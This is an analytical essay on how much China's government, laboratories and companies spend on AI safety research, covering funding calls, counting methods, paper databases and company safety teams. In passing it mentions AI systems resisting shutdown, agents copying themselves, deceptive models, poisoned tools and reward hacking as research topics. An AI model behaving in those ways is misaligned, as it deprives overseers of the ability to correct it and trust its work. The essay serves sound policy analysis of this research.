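Outsiders can learn less about this programme than about NSFC's. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) gives the deadlines and rules, but refers applicants to an online system or the university's research office for the topics. A project may have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, and must meet every target in the guide. These rules favour large teams and results that officials can measure. Showing that an agent completes a certain share of its experiments is much easier than showing that it would never resist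 being shut down.

Ministries run similar calls under the National Key R&D Programme. In December 2025, MIIT published application guides for seven of its special programmes in *工业和信息化部关于发布国家重点研发计划"工业软件"等7个重点专项2025年度项目申报指南的通知* (2025). The programmes cover industrial software, intelligent robots, 3D printing and laser manufacturing, new energy vehicles, scientific instruments, photonics, and advanced computing and software. Each bid must again cover all the work and targets under its topic, and bidders have at least 50 days to apply. None of the seven programmes has AI safety in its title, but a topic on robots or software could include AI safety research.

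### Provinces and cities

Sixth Tone reported that by January 2024 the local governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu had all issued measures to promote general AI or large models, and that some of these measures called for research on aligning such systems with human intentions. Beijing's city government also wanted benchmarks for assessing safety.

Provincial funding calls tend to include safety as a branch of cybersecurity or as one topic among many. In 2025, Fujian's science department offered 2 million yuan for one 18-month project on network and data security using "safety-enhanced" AI models, which would include looking for weaknesses in AI models and building a framework for assessing them. The same call offered 3 million yuan each for two projects on making large models cheaper to deploy. Hunan's 2026 research guide lists the "intrinsic safety" of large models under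 the same item as new architectures, reasoning, multi-agent systems and tools for science, so a team could apply under that item without doing any safety research.

In Shanghai, unusually, a call for research proposals can be compared with the resulting awards. In April 2025, the city's science commission and Shanghai AI Lab issued a call for basic research on large models, with grants of 500,000 yuan per project for the first phase. The commission's list of awards names 21 projects, along with each one's institution and leader. All were to run from 1 November 2025 to 30 October 2026, four months later than the call had planned.

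None of the 21 titles contains *anquan* or "alignment". The closest projects concern generated content:

- Zhao Cairong of Tongji University leads one on making language models more interpretable, so that people can trace where content came from.
- Ren Kui, at Zhejiang University's advanced research institute in Shanghai, leads one on detecting and tracing content in several media.
- Qian Zhenxing of Fudan University leads one on identifying such content.

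At the standard rate, these three projects received 1.5 million yuan in total. Their results could help companies comply with the labelling standard, and the Tongji project might also reveal something about how models work. Three other projects study research policy, including one on how to manage this funding programme.

Several of the remaining projects aim to make AI more autonomous. One direction in the call covered models that evolve by themselves through continual learning and feedback from their environment, but its goals and research content did not include studying the risks. Five months after the call, Shanghai AI Lab and its partners posted a paper, listed by AI Safety in China, on the dangers that can emerge when agents evolve this way. The lab therefore helped commission work on a capability while some of its own researchers were studying how it could go wrong. The two lines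 of research could complement each other, but only the capability research came from this call.

### What a grant's title can hide

NSFC's approval numbers make some awards easier to trace. The first digit identifies the department that gave the grant and the next two give the year, so grant 72472052 came from the management department in 2024. It went to He Jiaxun, a professor at East China Normal University, for a four-year project whose title begins with "AI alignment computing". The rest of the title is about brand values, smart products and brand strategy. A search of NSFC's awards for "alignment" would find it, although it is mainly a marketing project.

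In a 2025 paper, Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao of Beijing Normal University examined how psychological theories of values and moral decisions could help developers align AI with human values. They suggested building the mechanisms these theories describe into AI's design. One of their affiliations is a Beijing municipal key laboratory for "AI safety and superalignment". Superalignment usually means keeping AI under control when it is more capable than people.

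The paper credits funding from almost every level of the system: a national major science project, three NSFC grants, a Beijing city programme and a state key laboratory for general AI. All three NSFC grant numbers begin with 3, the code for life sciences, so none of the grants came from the information science department, which ran both special programmes on AI. NSFC approved two of the three in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so it probably meant them for research on psychology or the brain.

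A search limited to AI programmes would miss this support. Adding up the full value of all six sources would greatly overstate the paper's cost, because researchers often credit several grants that also pay for other work. The acknowledgement shows that public money supported people working on alignment, but not whether officials chose alignment as the subject of each grant.

### State-backed laboratories and the safety institutes

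A researcher at a state-backed laboratory may not need a grant with "safety" in its title. If a government pays for the laboratory's staff and computers through block funding, the director can assign some of them to safety. This is an advantage for frontier work, which needs computing power and access to large models. However, a laboratory's total budget does not show how much its director spends on safety.

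Shanghai AI Lab is the clearest case. Its researchers have tested whether agents copy themselves, and in July 2025 they released SafeWork-R1, a project meant to improve a model's safety and intelligence together. The lab also develops advanced models and helps choose research topics for others, as the Shanghai call shows. An estimate of safety funding would be equally misleading if it counted all the lab's spending or only the grants that mention safety.

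The municipal safety institutes, which Beijing and Shanghai both founded in 2024, have a narrower purpose. According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, no further news of the Shanghai institute had emerged by the end of that year. Beijing's institute has since published research, including an August 2025 paper on reducing the risk that further training will weaken a model's safeguards. A city's announcement of a new institute is therefore weak evidence of research spending until the institute produces work.

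The leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched it in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it is a network of existing organisations rather than a new national laboratory. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and CCID, an industrial research centre under MIIT.

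CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test models themselves, it leaves testing to its members. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible, but could not establish its exact relationship with the state.

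Adding a funding figure for CnAISDA to figures for its members would risk counting the same work twice, because Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT already had staff and did safety tests before they joined the network. The launch did not necessarily involve any new research money. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA largely to gain a role in global discussions, but they think its experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and could gain influence at home from their new status. If so, CnAISDA might affect funding indirectly by helping its members argue for more.

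### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and development, providing data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. It also supports the use of AI in cybersecurity management.

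The promise of research support covers AI in general, so officials could fulfil it by paying for faster training methods or new chips, without spending anything on alignment. Risk monitoring is a separate promise. The article does not rank the risks, and an agency could monitor them by testing models for harmful content, investigating incidents or watching for signs of loss of control.

Article 20 does not create a budget. It sets no amount or deadline, names no agency, and belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and promote. AI Safety in China concluded that the article works mainly as a policy signal and adds no binding duties for developers. Chinese governments allocate money through annual budgets, and bodies such as NSFC then divide their share among programmes. A ministry can now cite the law when it requests money for risk monitoring, but it could have made the same request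 before the amendment, and the finance ministry can still refuse.

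## Estimating how much China spends on AI safety research

China's government doesn't publish how much it spends on AI safety research. Its largest public record of research funding is NSFC's budget, which is organised by type of grant rather than subject. According to CGTN (2026), the 2026 budget covers 18 categories, including general projects, funds for young researchers and regional funds. The same category could fund research on deceptive models and on soil bacteria, so a total for AI safety has to be added up from individual grants.

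Published attempts to measure China's AI safety research mostly track things other than spending. In January 2024, Concordia AI judged that the state had yet to make a major investment, but it gave no total. Its July 2026 report counts papers and research groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI discussed AI safety funding again in its newsletter on 15 October 2026, but five days later EconoTimes still described a lack of targeted funding figures.

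Charity statistics don't measure state support for AI safety. EconoTimes cites an estimate by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan Data that scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in donations in 2023, just under a tenth of all giving. That figure covers every science, and the money came mainly from companies and individuals.

### The Georgetown estimate

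The best-known estimate of China's public spending on AI research as a whole is from 2019. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET, a Georgetown University centre, used open sources to estimate how much funding from the state's main research programmes went to AI. They concluded provisionally that the state had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, not the tens of billions some people had suggested. Schneider interviewed them about the work in the podcast episode *AI Basic Research in China and the U.S*.

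Their estimate is out of date because it predates ChatGPT, the generative AI rules and every funding call for the safety of large models. More recent analyses tend to examine a single funding channel, such as an NSFC call (Arcesati) or city subsidies for computing (Sun), without adding the channels together.

Estimating the share of funding that goes to safety is much harder than estimating the share that goes to AI. If an analyst overestimates AI's share of a large programme by half, the total is still roughly the right size. But when two reasonable analysts look at the same grant, one can count all of it as safety research and the other none.

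### Deciding what counts

The first difficulty is that *anquan* is a broad term. For example, the programme office's guide to the national major programme on AI's first call of 2026 allows for up to 43 projects, three of which come under a heading on "safe and trustworthy" services for scientific discovery. Those teams must build tools that catch an AI system's errors in scientific work, such as invented citations, reasoning that breaks physical laws, and experiments nobody could carry out. The tools must detect at least 90% of false citations and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15%.

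Most of this is about making AI reliable for scientists. But the task also covers "poisoned" external tools and errors that grow as agents pass work to each other, which both matter for agent safety. An analyst could count all three projects, part of each, or none as safety research.

Counting every task that mentions *anquan* would give 21 of the call's 43 projects, or 49%, while counting only the safety heading gives 7%. The difference comes from the call's largest task, on agents for science, which includes a safety requirement and accounts for up to 18 projects.

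Even when people agree that a topic includes safety, they still have to decide how much of its funding to count. Hunan's 2026 research guide lists the "intrinsic safety" of large models in one item with five other subjects. An even split would assign a sixth of the item's funding to safety, but the right share is zero if the winning team does no safety research.

### Amounts, years and double counting

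A funder's awards may differ from the spending planned in its call. NSFC's 2026 guide for its plan on explainable AI lists seven topics for about five of its smaller grants, so at least two topics will probably receive nothing. Award titles can also affect the estimate, since none of the 21 awards from the Shanghai call for research on large models mentioned safety in its title. The national AI programme will run its three hallucination projects as a "horse race", in which several teams attempt the same task. Funders can usually drop teams that fall behind, so three awards may not lead to three full payments.

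Most grants also last several years. Projects under NSFC's 2026 guide run from January 2027 to December 2029. An analyst could record the full value in 2026, when NSFC announced the call, or a third of it in each of the following three years. Either method is acceptable, but mixing the two will create false jumps in annual spending.

The number of grants is a poor measure of spending. Jin reported in *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects as Support* that NSFC would fund about 31% more projects in 2026 than in 2025. Its budget grew by only about 6%. Much of the increase in projects came from a programme for early-career researchers, where the number of grants rose by half. If safety grants also rose by 31%, the money for them might have grown far less.

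Joint funding can lead analysts to count the same money twice. Jiangsu province and its cities split the cost of some basic research projects equally. Jiangsu's 2026 call caps the province's share at 1.5 million yuan per project, so a project could receive up to 3 million in total. If the province and the city each list such a project at its full value, an analyst who adds the two lists will count 6 million.

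Matching requirements can produce a much larger error. Every task in the national AI programme's call must have at least four yuan of matching money for each yuan from the central state. Suppose a project receives 10 million yuan from the programme. Its total budget would be at least 50 million, and counting all of that as central funding would overstate the grant at least fivefold. The rest might come from a company, or from a city government that also reports it as local research spending.

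It isn't always obvious whether matching money is public. NSFC and companies jointly pay for an enterprise fund, whose grants average about 2.6 million yuan for smaller projects and 10 million for larger ones, according to NSFC's guide to the fund's second 2026 call. One of the companies, the China National Petroleum Corporation, is state-owned. An economist might count its contribution as public money, while a study of science budgets would leave it out. The project it proposed is on plastics, but the same question would arise if a state-owned telecoms company paid for AI safety research.

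### Money outside the published calls

Safety spending from block funding could be larger than all the safety grants combined. A hypothetical state-backed laboratory with a budget of 1 billion yuan would spend 50 million yuan on safety if its director allocated 5%, and 200 million if the director allocated 20%. The laboratory might not announce the amount, and a search of grants would not find it.

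Local spending is hard to total because each province and city publishes its own funding calls in its own format, and some never publish a list of winners. An estimate based only on Beijing and Shanghai would miss Fujian's cybersecurity project and Hunan's item on large models. Scaling those two cities' figures up to the whole country would probably make the estimate less accurate, because they have an unusually large share of China's AI researchers.

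Some national programmes are only partly public. NYU Shanghai's notice for the national AI programme left out the topics, but South China Agricultural University's research office hosted the full guide, so outsiders can learn about the 43 projects. The guide gives no funding amount for any of them. Analysts can at best count projects, and they can count only the "open" ones.

These omissions all make an estimate too low, while double counting and broad definitions make it too high. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. A careful estimate would keep the funding channels separate and leave undisclosed amounts blank instead of entering zero.

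### Yuan and dollars

Converting yuan into dollars adds further error. CGTN's article gives NSFC's 2026 science fund as 41.86 billion yuan, or about $6.15 billion, which implies 6.81 yuan to the dollar. The same article converts the foundation's spending over 40 years at about 6.91. At the second rate, the 2026 fund would be about $90 million smaller, a difference many times the value of any call for AI safety research described so far.

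Purchasing power makes a much bigger difference, because a yuan buys more in China than its exchange value buys in the United States, particularly when spent on salaries. At an assumed purchasing-power rate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar, the same budget would be worth about $12 billion. That rate is reasonable for a doctoral student's wages but not for advanced chips, which cost a Chinese laboratory at least as much as an American one. AI safety research needs both staff and chips, so neither the exchange rate nor the purchasing-power rate is right for a whole project.

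### A worked example

The basic calculation is simple. Let *aᵢ* be the amount of grant *i*, and *sᵢ* the share of it that counts as safety research, between 0 and 1. Total spending *S* is then:

*S* = Σ *aᵢ* × *sᵢ*

NSFC's 2026 call on explainable AI is a useful test because its guide gives amounts and describes the topics in detail. NSFC planned about five grants of 2 million yuan each and about four of 3 to 5 million each, for a total of about 22 to 30 million yuan.

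A narrow rule counts a grant only if the title of its topic mentions safety. None of the 11 titles does, so the total under this rule is zero.

A wide rule also counts research on robustness (how well a model copes with unusual conditions) and interpretability (how well people can explain what a model does). *The State of AI Safety in China* also used both as categories when it sorted papers on frontier AI safety, although it counted only research on large models or on AI for science.

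Applying the wide rule requires several assumptions:

- NSFC makes exactly five smaller and four larger awards, with no more than one per topic.
- The larger projects on how neural networks train and on "world models" each divide their money evenly among their four numbered tasks in the guide.
- In the project on how neural networks train, three tasks count as interpretability because they try to explain the training process. The fourth, designing a new architecture, does not count.
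- In the project on "world models", two tasks count: one on coping with rare events, and one on uncertainty, limits on risk and safe decisions.
- Half of a smaller project on scientific imaging counts, because NSFC asks for an explainable method and better measures of uncertainty. This topic may not win an award.
- No other topic counts.

| Topic | Award, million yuan | Narrow share | Wide share | Wide total, million yuan |
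|---|---|---|---|---|
| How neural networks train | 3–5 | 0 | 3/4 | 2.25–3.75 |
| World models | 3–5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Scientific imaging | 0 or 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0–1 |
| The other eight topics | 14–20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole call | 22–30 | 0 | | 3.75–7.25 |

The wide rule gives between 3.75 and 7.25 million yuan, or 17% to 24% of the call. Over the grants' three years, that is about 1.3 to 2.4 million yuan a year. The figures cover only direct costs, not the host institutions' overheads.

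Using an even wider rule, an analyst could count the whole call, including projects on fusion reactors and aircraft engines, for a total of up to 30 million yuan. The justification would be that NSFC says the plan exists because deep learning is not robust, is hard to explain and depends too heavily on data.

The estimate depends most on the assumption about neural network training. The guide asks researchers to explain why larger models perform better and why training sometimes becomes unstable, largely so that developers can train models more efficiently. Treating this as capability research would set its share to zero, leaving 1.5 to 3.5 million yuan. This narrower count is probably closer to what most people mean by safety research.

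The narrow rule does count some funding in NSFC's 2024 special programme on data science and AI, where one of the three topics under the safety heading has "safety" in its own name. If NSFC split the budget evenly among all twelve topics, the rule would count about 2.9 million yuan, compared with 8.75 million for the whole heading. The rule would miss the topic on aligning values, which is closer to frontier safety than the copyright work in the topic the rule includes.

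### How large are these sums?

The 8.75 million yuan for the named safety topics is about 0.02% of NSFC's 2026 science fund. This percentage doesn't measure safety's share of the budget, because the grants last two years while the budget covers one, and researchers can also get funding for safety projects in NSFC's main round, where they aren't listed under a separate heading.

AI safety's share also depends on which total is used. The science fund makes up 81.71% of NSFC's general public budget, according to CGTN, so that budget totals about 51 billion yuan. Because the fund pays for physics, medicine and every other basic science, a small share for AI safety would be unsurprising even if officials cared about it a great deal. AI safety's share of AI research funding would be more informative, but NSFC's budget has no line for AI either.

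City subsidies for computing power give another sense of scale:

| Place | Computing subsidy | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | First batch of vouchers, March 2025 | Nearly 200 million yuan for about 40 companies |
| Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing | Annual vouchers | 100 million yuan a year |
| Hangzhou | Annual programme | 250 million yuan a year |

NSFC's three safety topics have 8.75 million yuan in total. Hangzhou's subsidy for a single year is nearly 29 times that amount. In Yizhuang, one company can receive up to 20 million yuan, more than twice the NSFC total. These figures come from Sun (2026), *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*.

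However, these are different kinds of spending. The vouchers refund part of what companies pay for computing. Sun notes that Yizhuang and Hangzhou refund a larger part if the company uses Chinese chips, so the vouchers also partly support the domestic chip industry. A company could use subsidised computing to test a model's safety, so the vouchers are not purely spending on capabilities. The vouchers do show that Chinese cities can provide hundreds of millions of yuan for AI when they consider something urgent.

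### Comparisons with Britain and the United States

Foreign figures are just as easy to misuse. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which later became its AI Safety Institute. At nine yuan to the pound, that is around 900 million yuan, roughly a hundred times the funding for the NSFC safety topics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the British announcement also covered building up Britain's abilities in foundation models, and the institute employs people to test models as well as funding research.

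In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 budget for the country's new AI safety institute, which is a government office, not a grant programme. A closer match for NSFC's call is the $20 million programme on safe learning systems that the US National Science Foundation opened in 2023, funded partly by the private funder Open Philanthropy. It was worth about 136 million yuan at CGTN's exchange rate for 2026, or about 16 times the funding for the NSFC topics. It also covered more than frontier safety, since it included the safety of any system that relies on machine learning.

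All three figures date from when the programmes began, so they are not current budgets, and they exclude other public research on AI safety. They suggest that Britain and the United States have committed more money than China to work explicitly labelled AI safety. They don't establish that the two countries spend more in total, because Chinese laboratories may do similar work with block funding.

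CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to these institutes, but its spending is hard to compare with theirs. The Carnegie Endowment noted that little had been publicly reported about it, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described it as an all-star team with limited resources. Its budget is not public, and it leaves testing to its members, so a comparison with the British institute should include what Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and other members spend on safety tests as well as the network's own costs.

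### Proposals for a minimum share

Several prominent Chinese experts have called for safety to receive a fixed minimum share of AI resources. Sixth Tone reported three versions from November 2023:

| Who | Minimum for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others, in an international appeal | One third | AI research and development funding |
| Lee Kai-Fu, founder of an AI start-up and former head of Google China | One fifth | Researchers |
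| Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua | 10% | Capital |

By the spring of 2024, Concordia AI had listed minimum funding levels among the safety topics Chinese experts were discussing. Lee's proposed minimum is based on the number of researchers, while Zhang's is based on spending. A company with 100 researchers and an annual budget of 1 billion yuan, most of it for chips, would meet Lee's minimum if 20 of the researchers worked on safety at a cost of 1 million yuan each. But it would spend only 2% of its budget on safety, far below Zhang's 10%, and its safety team might have too little computing power to study the company's largest models.

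A minimum share would protect safety research when a laboratory or ministry is under pressure to spend everything on better models. It would also encourage researchers to enter the field, since they could expect the money to continue. The main objection is that it rewards relabelling. A company could reach its quota by classing content filters as safety research, which would be accurate under the usual meaning of *anquan*. A fixed share could also force a funder to support weak proposals in a year with few good ones.

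Whether NSFC's explainable AI call meets a minimum would depend on how safety research is defined. Under the narrow rule, 0% of the call counts, so it fails every minimum. Under the wide rule, 17% to 24% counts, which would satisfy a 10% minimum but not a minimum of one third. If the call's stated purpose is enough for all of it to count, it passes every minimum. Officials could therefore move from failure to full compliance by changing the definition and leaving the grants the same.

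Checking compliance would require a written definition that separates frontier safety from content control, data security and general reliability. The funder would have to publish the amount of every award, the share assigned to safety and the total for AI research, with matching funds listed separately. Outside reviewers could then check the safety shares claimed at the start against a sample of final reports. State-backed laboratories would also have to report staff time and computing power, because their block funding doesn't pass through individual grants.

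NSFC could do some of this with its current forms. Applicants to the explainable AI plan already choose up to five subject codes and must explain how their project differs from related ones they hold under other state programmes. A code for frontier AI safety would make these grants much easier to find, and the explanations could help reviewers spot double counting. But applicants would choose the code themselves, and if safety funding were plentiful, some would choose it for projects that had little to do with safety.

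Company spending would be harder to check. Companies pay for much of China's AI development, and a competitor could learn a lot from a full account of how they use their researchers and chips. A regulator could inspect the accounts confidentially, but outsiders would have to trust its definition of safety without seeing which spending it had counted.

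## Research papers and researchers' accounts as evidence of funding

Budgets and funding calls show only part of the spending on AI safety research, so analysts often count research papers and consider what people in the field report about funding.

### How Concordia AI counts papers

Concordia AI keeps a public database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, starting in April 2023. Its staff set out the rules in the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. A paper or preprint qualifies if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and it studies a large model or an AI model for science. Concordia AI leaves out safety research on smaller models to keep the dataset clearly defined. It also leaves out work on military AI and work on protecting models from theft.

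These rules make the count much narrower than the term *anquan*, but it still includes some work that has little to do with severe risks. For example, the "systemic safety" category covers watermarks and deepfake detection as well as biological and chemical misuse. The database also misses a good deal of interpretability research, because researchers often do it on small models.

Concordia AI credits research groups through "anchor" authors, the last two or three names on a paper, who probably guided the research. A group is "key" if at least one of its members has anchored at least three papers. A doctoral student who did most of the work as first author earns the group no credit. A joint paper can also count for several groups, so if three professors at different universities anchor the same three papers, all three groups become key.

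A key group is not necessarily funded with Chinese public money. The 11 groups on the 2024 list included a team at Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of the groups' locations because the researchers who wrote the relevant papers were in the United States.

### The growth in papers

The latest figures come from Concordia AI's July 2026 report, as EconoTimes summarised it. Set beside the earlier ones, they show a steep rise:

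| Period | Papers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from April | About 7 | Average |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | Average |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The first two rows are averages over many months and the last two are counts for single months, so dividing 57 by 7 to get an eightfold rise is slightly misleading. Researchers tend to post preprints around conference deadlines, which can make one month unusually busy. If papers appeared independently of each other, chance alone would typically move a monthly count of 57 by seven or eight in either direction. The increase of 21 papers between June 2025 and April 2026 is more than chance would usually produce, but the exact growth rate of 58% is unreliable.

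April 2026 was probably not an unusual month. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded after a two-week visit in July 2026, host Nathan Labenz put the database's count at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. He called this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023. Concordia AI's own average for 2023 was higher, so eightfold is the better estimate.

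Output held steady during 2024, and at the end of that year Concordia AI wondered whether interest had levelled off after the excitement that followed ChatGPT. Monthly output then doubled by June 2025.

Judging whether Chinese researchers are paying more attention to safety also requires knowing how fast other Chinese AI research grew. The best comparison is with papers on large models, since the database excludes nearly everything else. If those papers also increased eightfold, safety's share did not change, and the rise in safety papers mainly reflects the popularity of large models.

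### The growth in research groups

Concordia AI listed 13 key groups in October 2023, 11 in May 2024, 24 in December 2024 and 28 in July 2026.

The number of groups fell to 11 because Concordia AI adopted a stricter rule, requiring three frontier safety papers in the past year, and removed five groups that didn't meet it. It also merged two Tsinghua groups whose work had the same leader, and added four new groups.

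The jump from 11 to 24 key groups is harder to interpret, because the monthly number of papers barely changed in those seven months. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. But some groups may have qualified without publishing any faster, because they had more time to collect three papers. If the December list drew on the whole database, they had about 20 months, compared with about a year for the May list. A professor who anchors two papers a year would miss the threshold after 12 months but reach it after 18.

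From December 2024 to the 2026 report, the number of groups rose by only a sixth while monthly output roughly tripled. Established groups may have become much more productive, or many of the new papers may come from people who have anchored only one or two. The second explanation would suggest that safety is becoming a side interest for many Chinese AI researchers, which differs from growth in a few specialised laboratories.

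Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. This is normal for Chinese AI research, which generally relies on universities and public institutes, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). The article also reports that about 60% of AI papers involve more than one institution, so an institution's share of papers is easy to misread. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's report, or five or six a month at April's rate, but it may have supplied one in ten of the authors on some papers and nearly all of them on others.

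### What papers reveal about money

The paper count shows that funding calls with safety in their headings pay for very little of the research. If the money in NSFC's 2024 special programme was split evenly among its topics, the three safety topics received about 4.4 million yuan a year. At April 2026's rate, Chinese researchers write 684 frontier safety papers a year. Spread across that many papers, the money would come to about 6,400 yuan ($940) each, which might cover a doctoral student's living costs for a month or two, with nothing left for computing. Most of the funding must come from elsewhere, such as general grants, block funding, companies or the employers of foreign co-authors.

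The timing supports the same conclusion. NSFC was still accepting applications for that programme in December 2024, when output had already risen from about seven papers a month to 18.

The size of the other funding sources is much harder to work out. A few students can write a paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules using little more than paid access to the models. Testing agents built on 21 models, or training a large model from scratch to study how deception develops, may cost hundreds of times as much. Eight times as many papers could mean eight times the spending, or much less if researchers moved into the cheapest topics.

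Acknowledgements offer more detail, because Chinese researchers usually list the numbers of the grants that supported a paper. Someone could take every paper in the database from one year, look up each grant, and work out:

- what share of the papers credit any public money
- how many of the grants mention safety or alignment in their titles
- how many date from before ChatGPT, when their holders must have proposed something else
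- whether company laboratories rely on state grants

The third of these would help show who chose the subject. If most safety papers resemble the one by the Beijing Normal University psychologists, who credited grants awarded before ChatGPT's release, researchers moved into the field on their own initiative, using money that officials had approved for something else. Many recent grants with "alignment" in the title would suggest that NSFC reviewers had come to accept the subject.

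Such a study would still not produce a total in yuan. Authors have a reason to credit as many grants as they can, since each paper helps show a funder that its project succeeded. Block funding, which pays for salaries and electricity, may have no grant number to cite. Many AI conferences review papers anonymously, so authors remove the acknowledgements from the submitted version, and some preprints lack them too. A paper without acknowledgements may therefore have had substantial public support.

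Analysts have used the method on Chinese state-backed laboratories for other purposes. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced an investigation by the firm Strategy Risks into Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from Shanghai AI Lab. Since 2020, the two had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers, and the acknowledgements repeatedly listed American and British government funding. The investigation was about surveillance, but it illustrates a problem for studies of safety papers, because an American grant in the acknowledgements may have paid only the American co-author, and a Chinese grant only the Chinese one.

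### Independent researchers and the law on donations

People who work outside universities and companies describe a severe lack of money. Nick Corvino, whom the Carnegie Endowment lists as a visiting researcher on China, AI and biosecurity, published an essay on the subject in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Companies that sell safety services have difficulty finding paying customers when regulators do not require most frontier tests.

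*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar situation in the field's early days. Its author knew of only one group in China doing technical alignment work, whose founder paid for everything personally and could not navigate Western nonprofits' funding process. But the author was looking at online forums used mostly by expatriates and people living abroad. Concordia AI's first list of key groups, in October 2023, had 13 entries, mostly at universities. Corvino's phrase should not be applied to Chinese safety research as a whole, because independent researchers can be desperately short of money while university research grows quickly.

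Chinese law helps explain the difference. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit may carry out or finance activities in China only if it registers an office there or files each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project. A foundation supporting a professor at Tsinghua has an obvious partner in the university, but three researchers who have just left their jobs to study deceptive models have no institution to receive the money.

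Domestic donors face fewer legal obstacles, but they may be reluctant for other reasons. China's modern charitable sector expanded after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and got its main law in 2016. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The amendment does not forbid donations for research on loss of control, but a cautious donor may prefer a hospital or a scholarship fund. Labenz found philanthropy more conservative in China than in the United States, and described most Chinese nonprofits as service organisations dealing with familiar social problems.

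Most of the money also comes from companies. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimate that companies gave 115.6 billion yuan in 2023, compared with 33.9 billion from individuals. The American AI safety field grew out of a few wealthy people's support for an idea that most experts considered eccentric. A company that depends on good relations with officials has less reason to take such a risk.

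New initiatives therefore tend to start inside established institutions. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub, where Labenz heard speakers name Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as their models. Constellation and LISA are meeting places and workspaces for a field with many independent organisations, whereas the new hub belongs to a university. A European professor who is moving to Tsinghua sits on its founding board. Being part of a university gives researchers a legal home and access to students, but probably makes it harder to pursue topics the university considers too speculative or political.

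### Safety work inside companies

Accounts of how companies treat safety conflict, and most come from unnamed people. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what its contributors learned around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, concluded that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with the rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Labenz attended the same conference and met executives of a large technology company who insisted they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear ones.

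Both sets of sources had something to gain. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip restrictions undermine safety by leaving laboratories with too little computing power for tests, which is also an argument for lifting the restrictions. The executives had reason to impress a visiting American podcaster. Both accounts could be accurate, since Labenz also heard that large, established companies do more safety work than start-ups rushing to catch up with competitors.

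If Graylin is right, company spending on safety will roughly follow what regulators require. That spending could be substantial, because testing a chatbot for 31 risks and updating a keyword library every week takes staff. But little of it would go to frontier safety until regulators require tests for deception or dangerous knowledge.

Published test results are a poor guide to the amount of funding. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, nine of which had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Concordia AI's 2026 report found that five of ten major companies had recently published at least one safety evaluation alongside a model. The figures are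 compatible because SemiAnalysis counted models and Concordia AI counted companies, so a company that reports on one model in 30 can still be among the five. Companies may also test models without publishing the results.

Staff numbers would be more useful as evidence of funding. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimated that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a large AI safety community in China, and some of their students work at these companies. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and consider delays too costly. As a result, few people check for reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the task properly.

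A safety team of five to ten people would meet Lee Kai-Fu's proposed minimum of one fifth of researchers only in a company with 25 to 50 researchers. The team-size estimate is informal and may leave out the people who handle content rules and registration. CMLKevin and Sun were also looking for donations and partners for a project to fill the gap they described. A month earlier, a Concordia AI newsletter headline had mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance. That may change the estimate, depending on how many of the department's staff are new and how many ByteDance moved from other teams.

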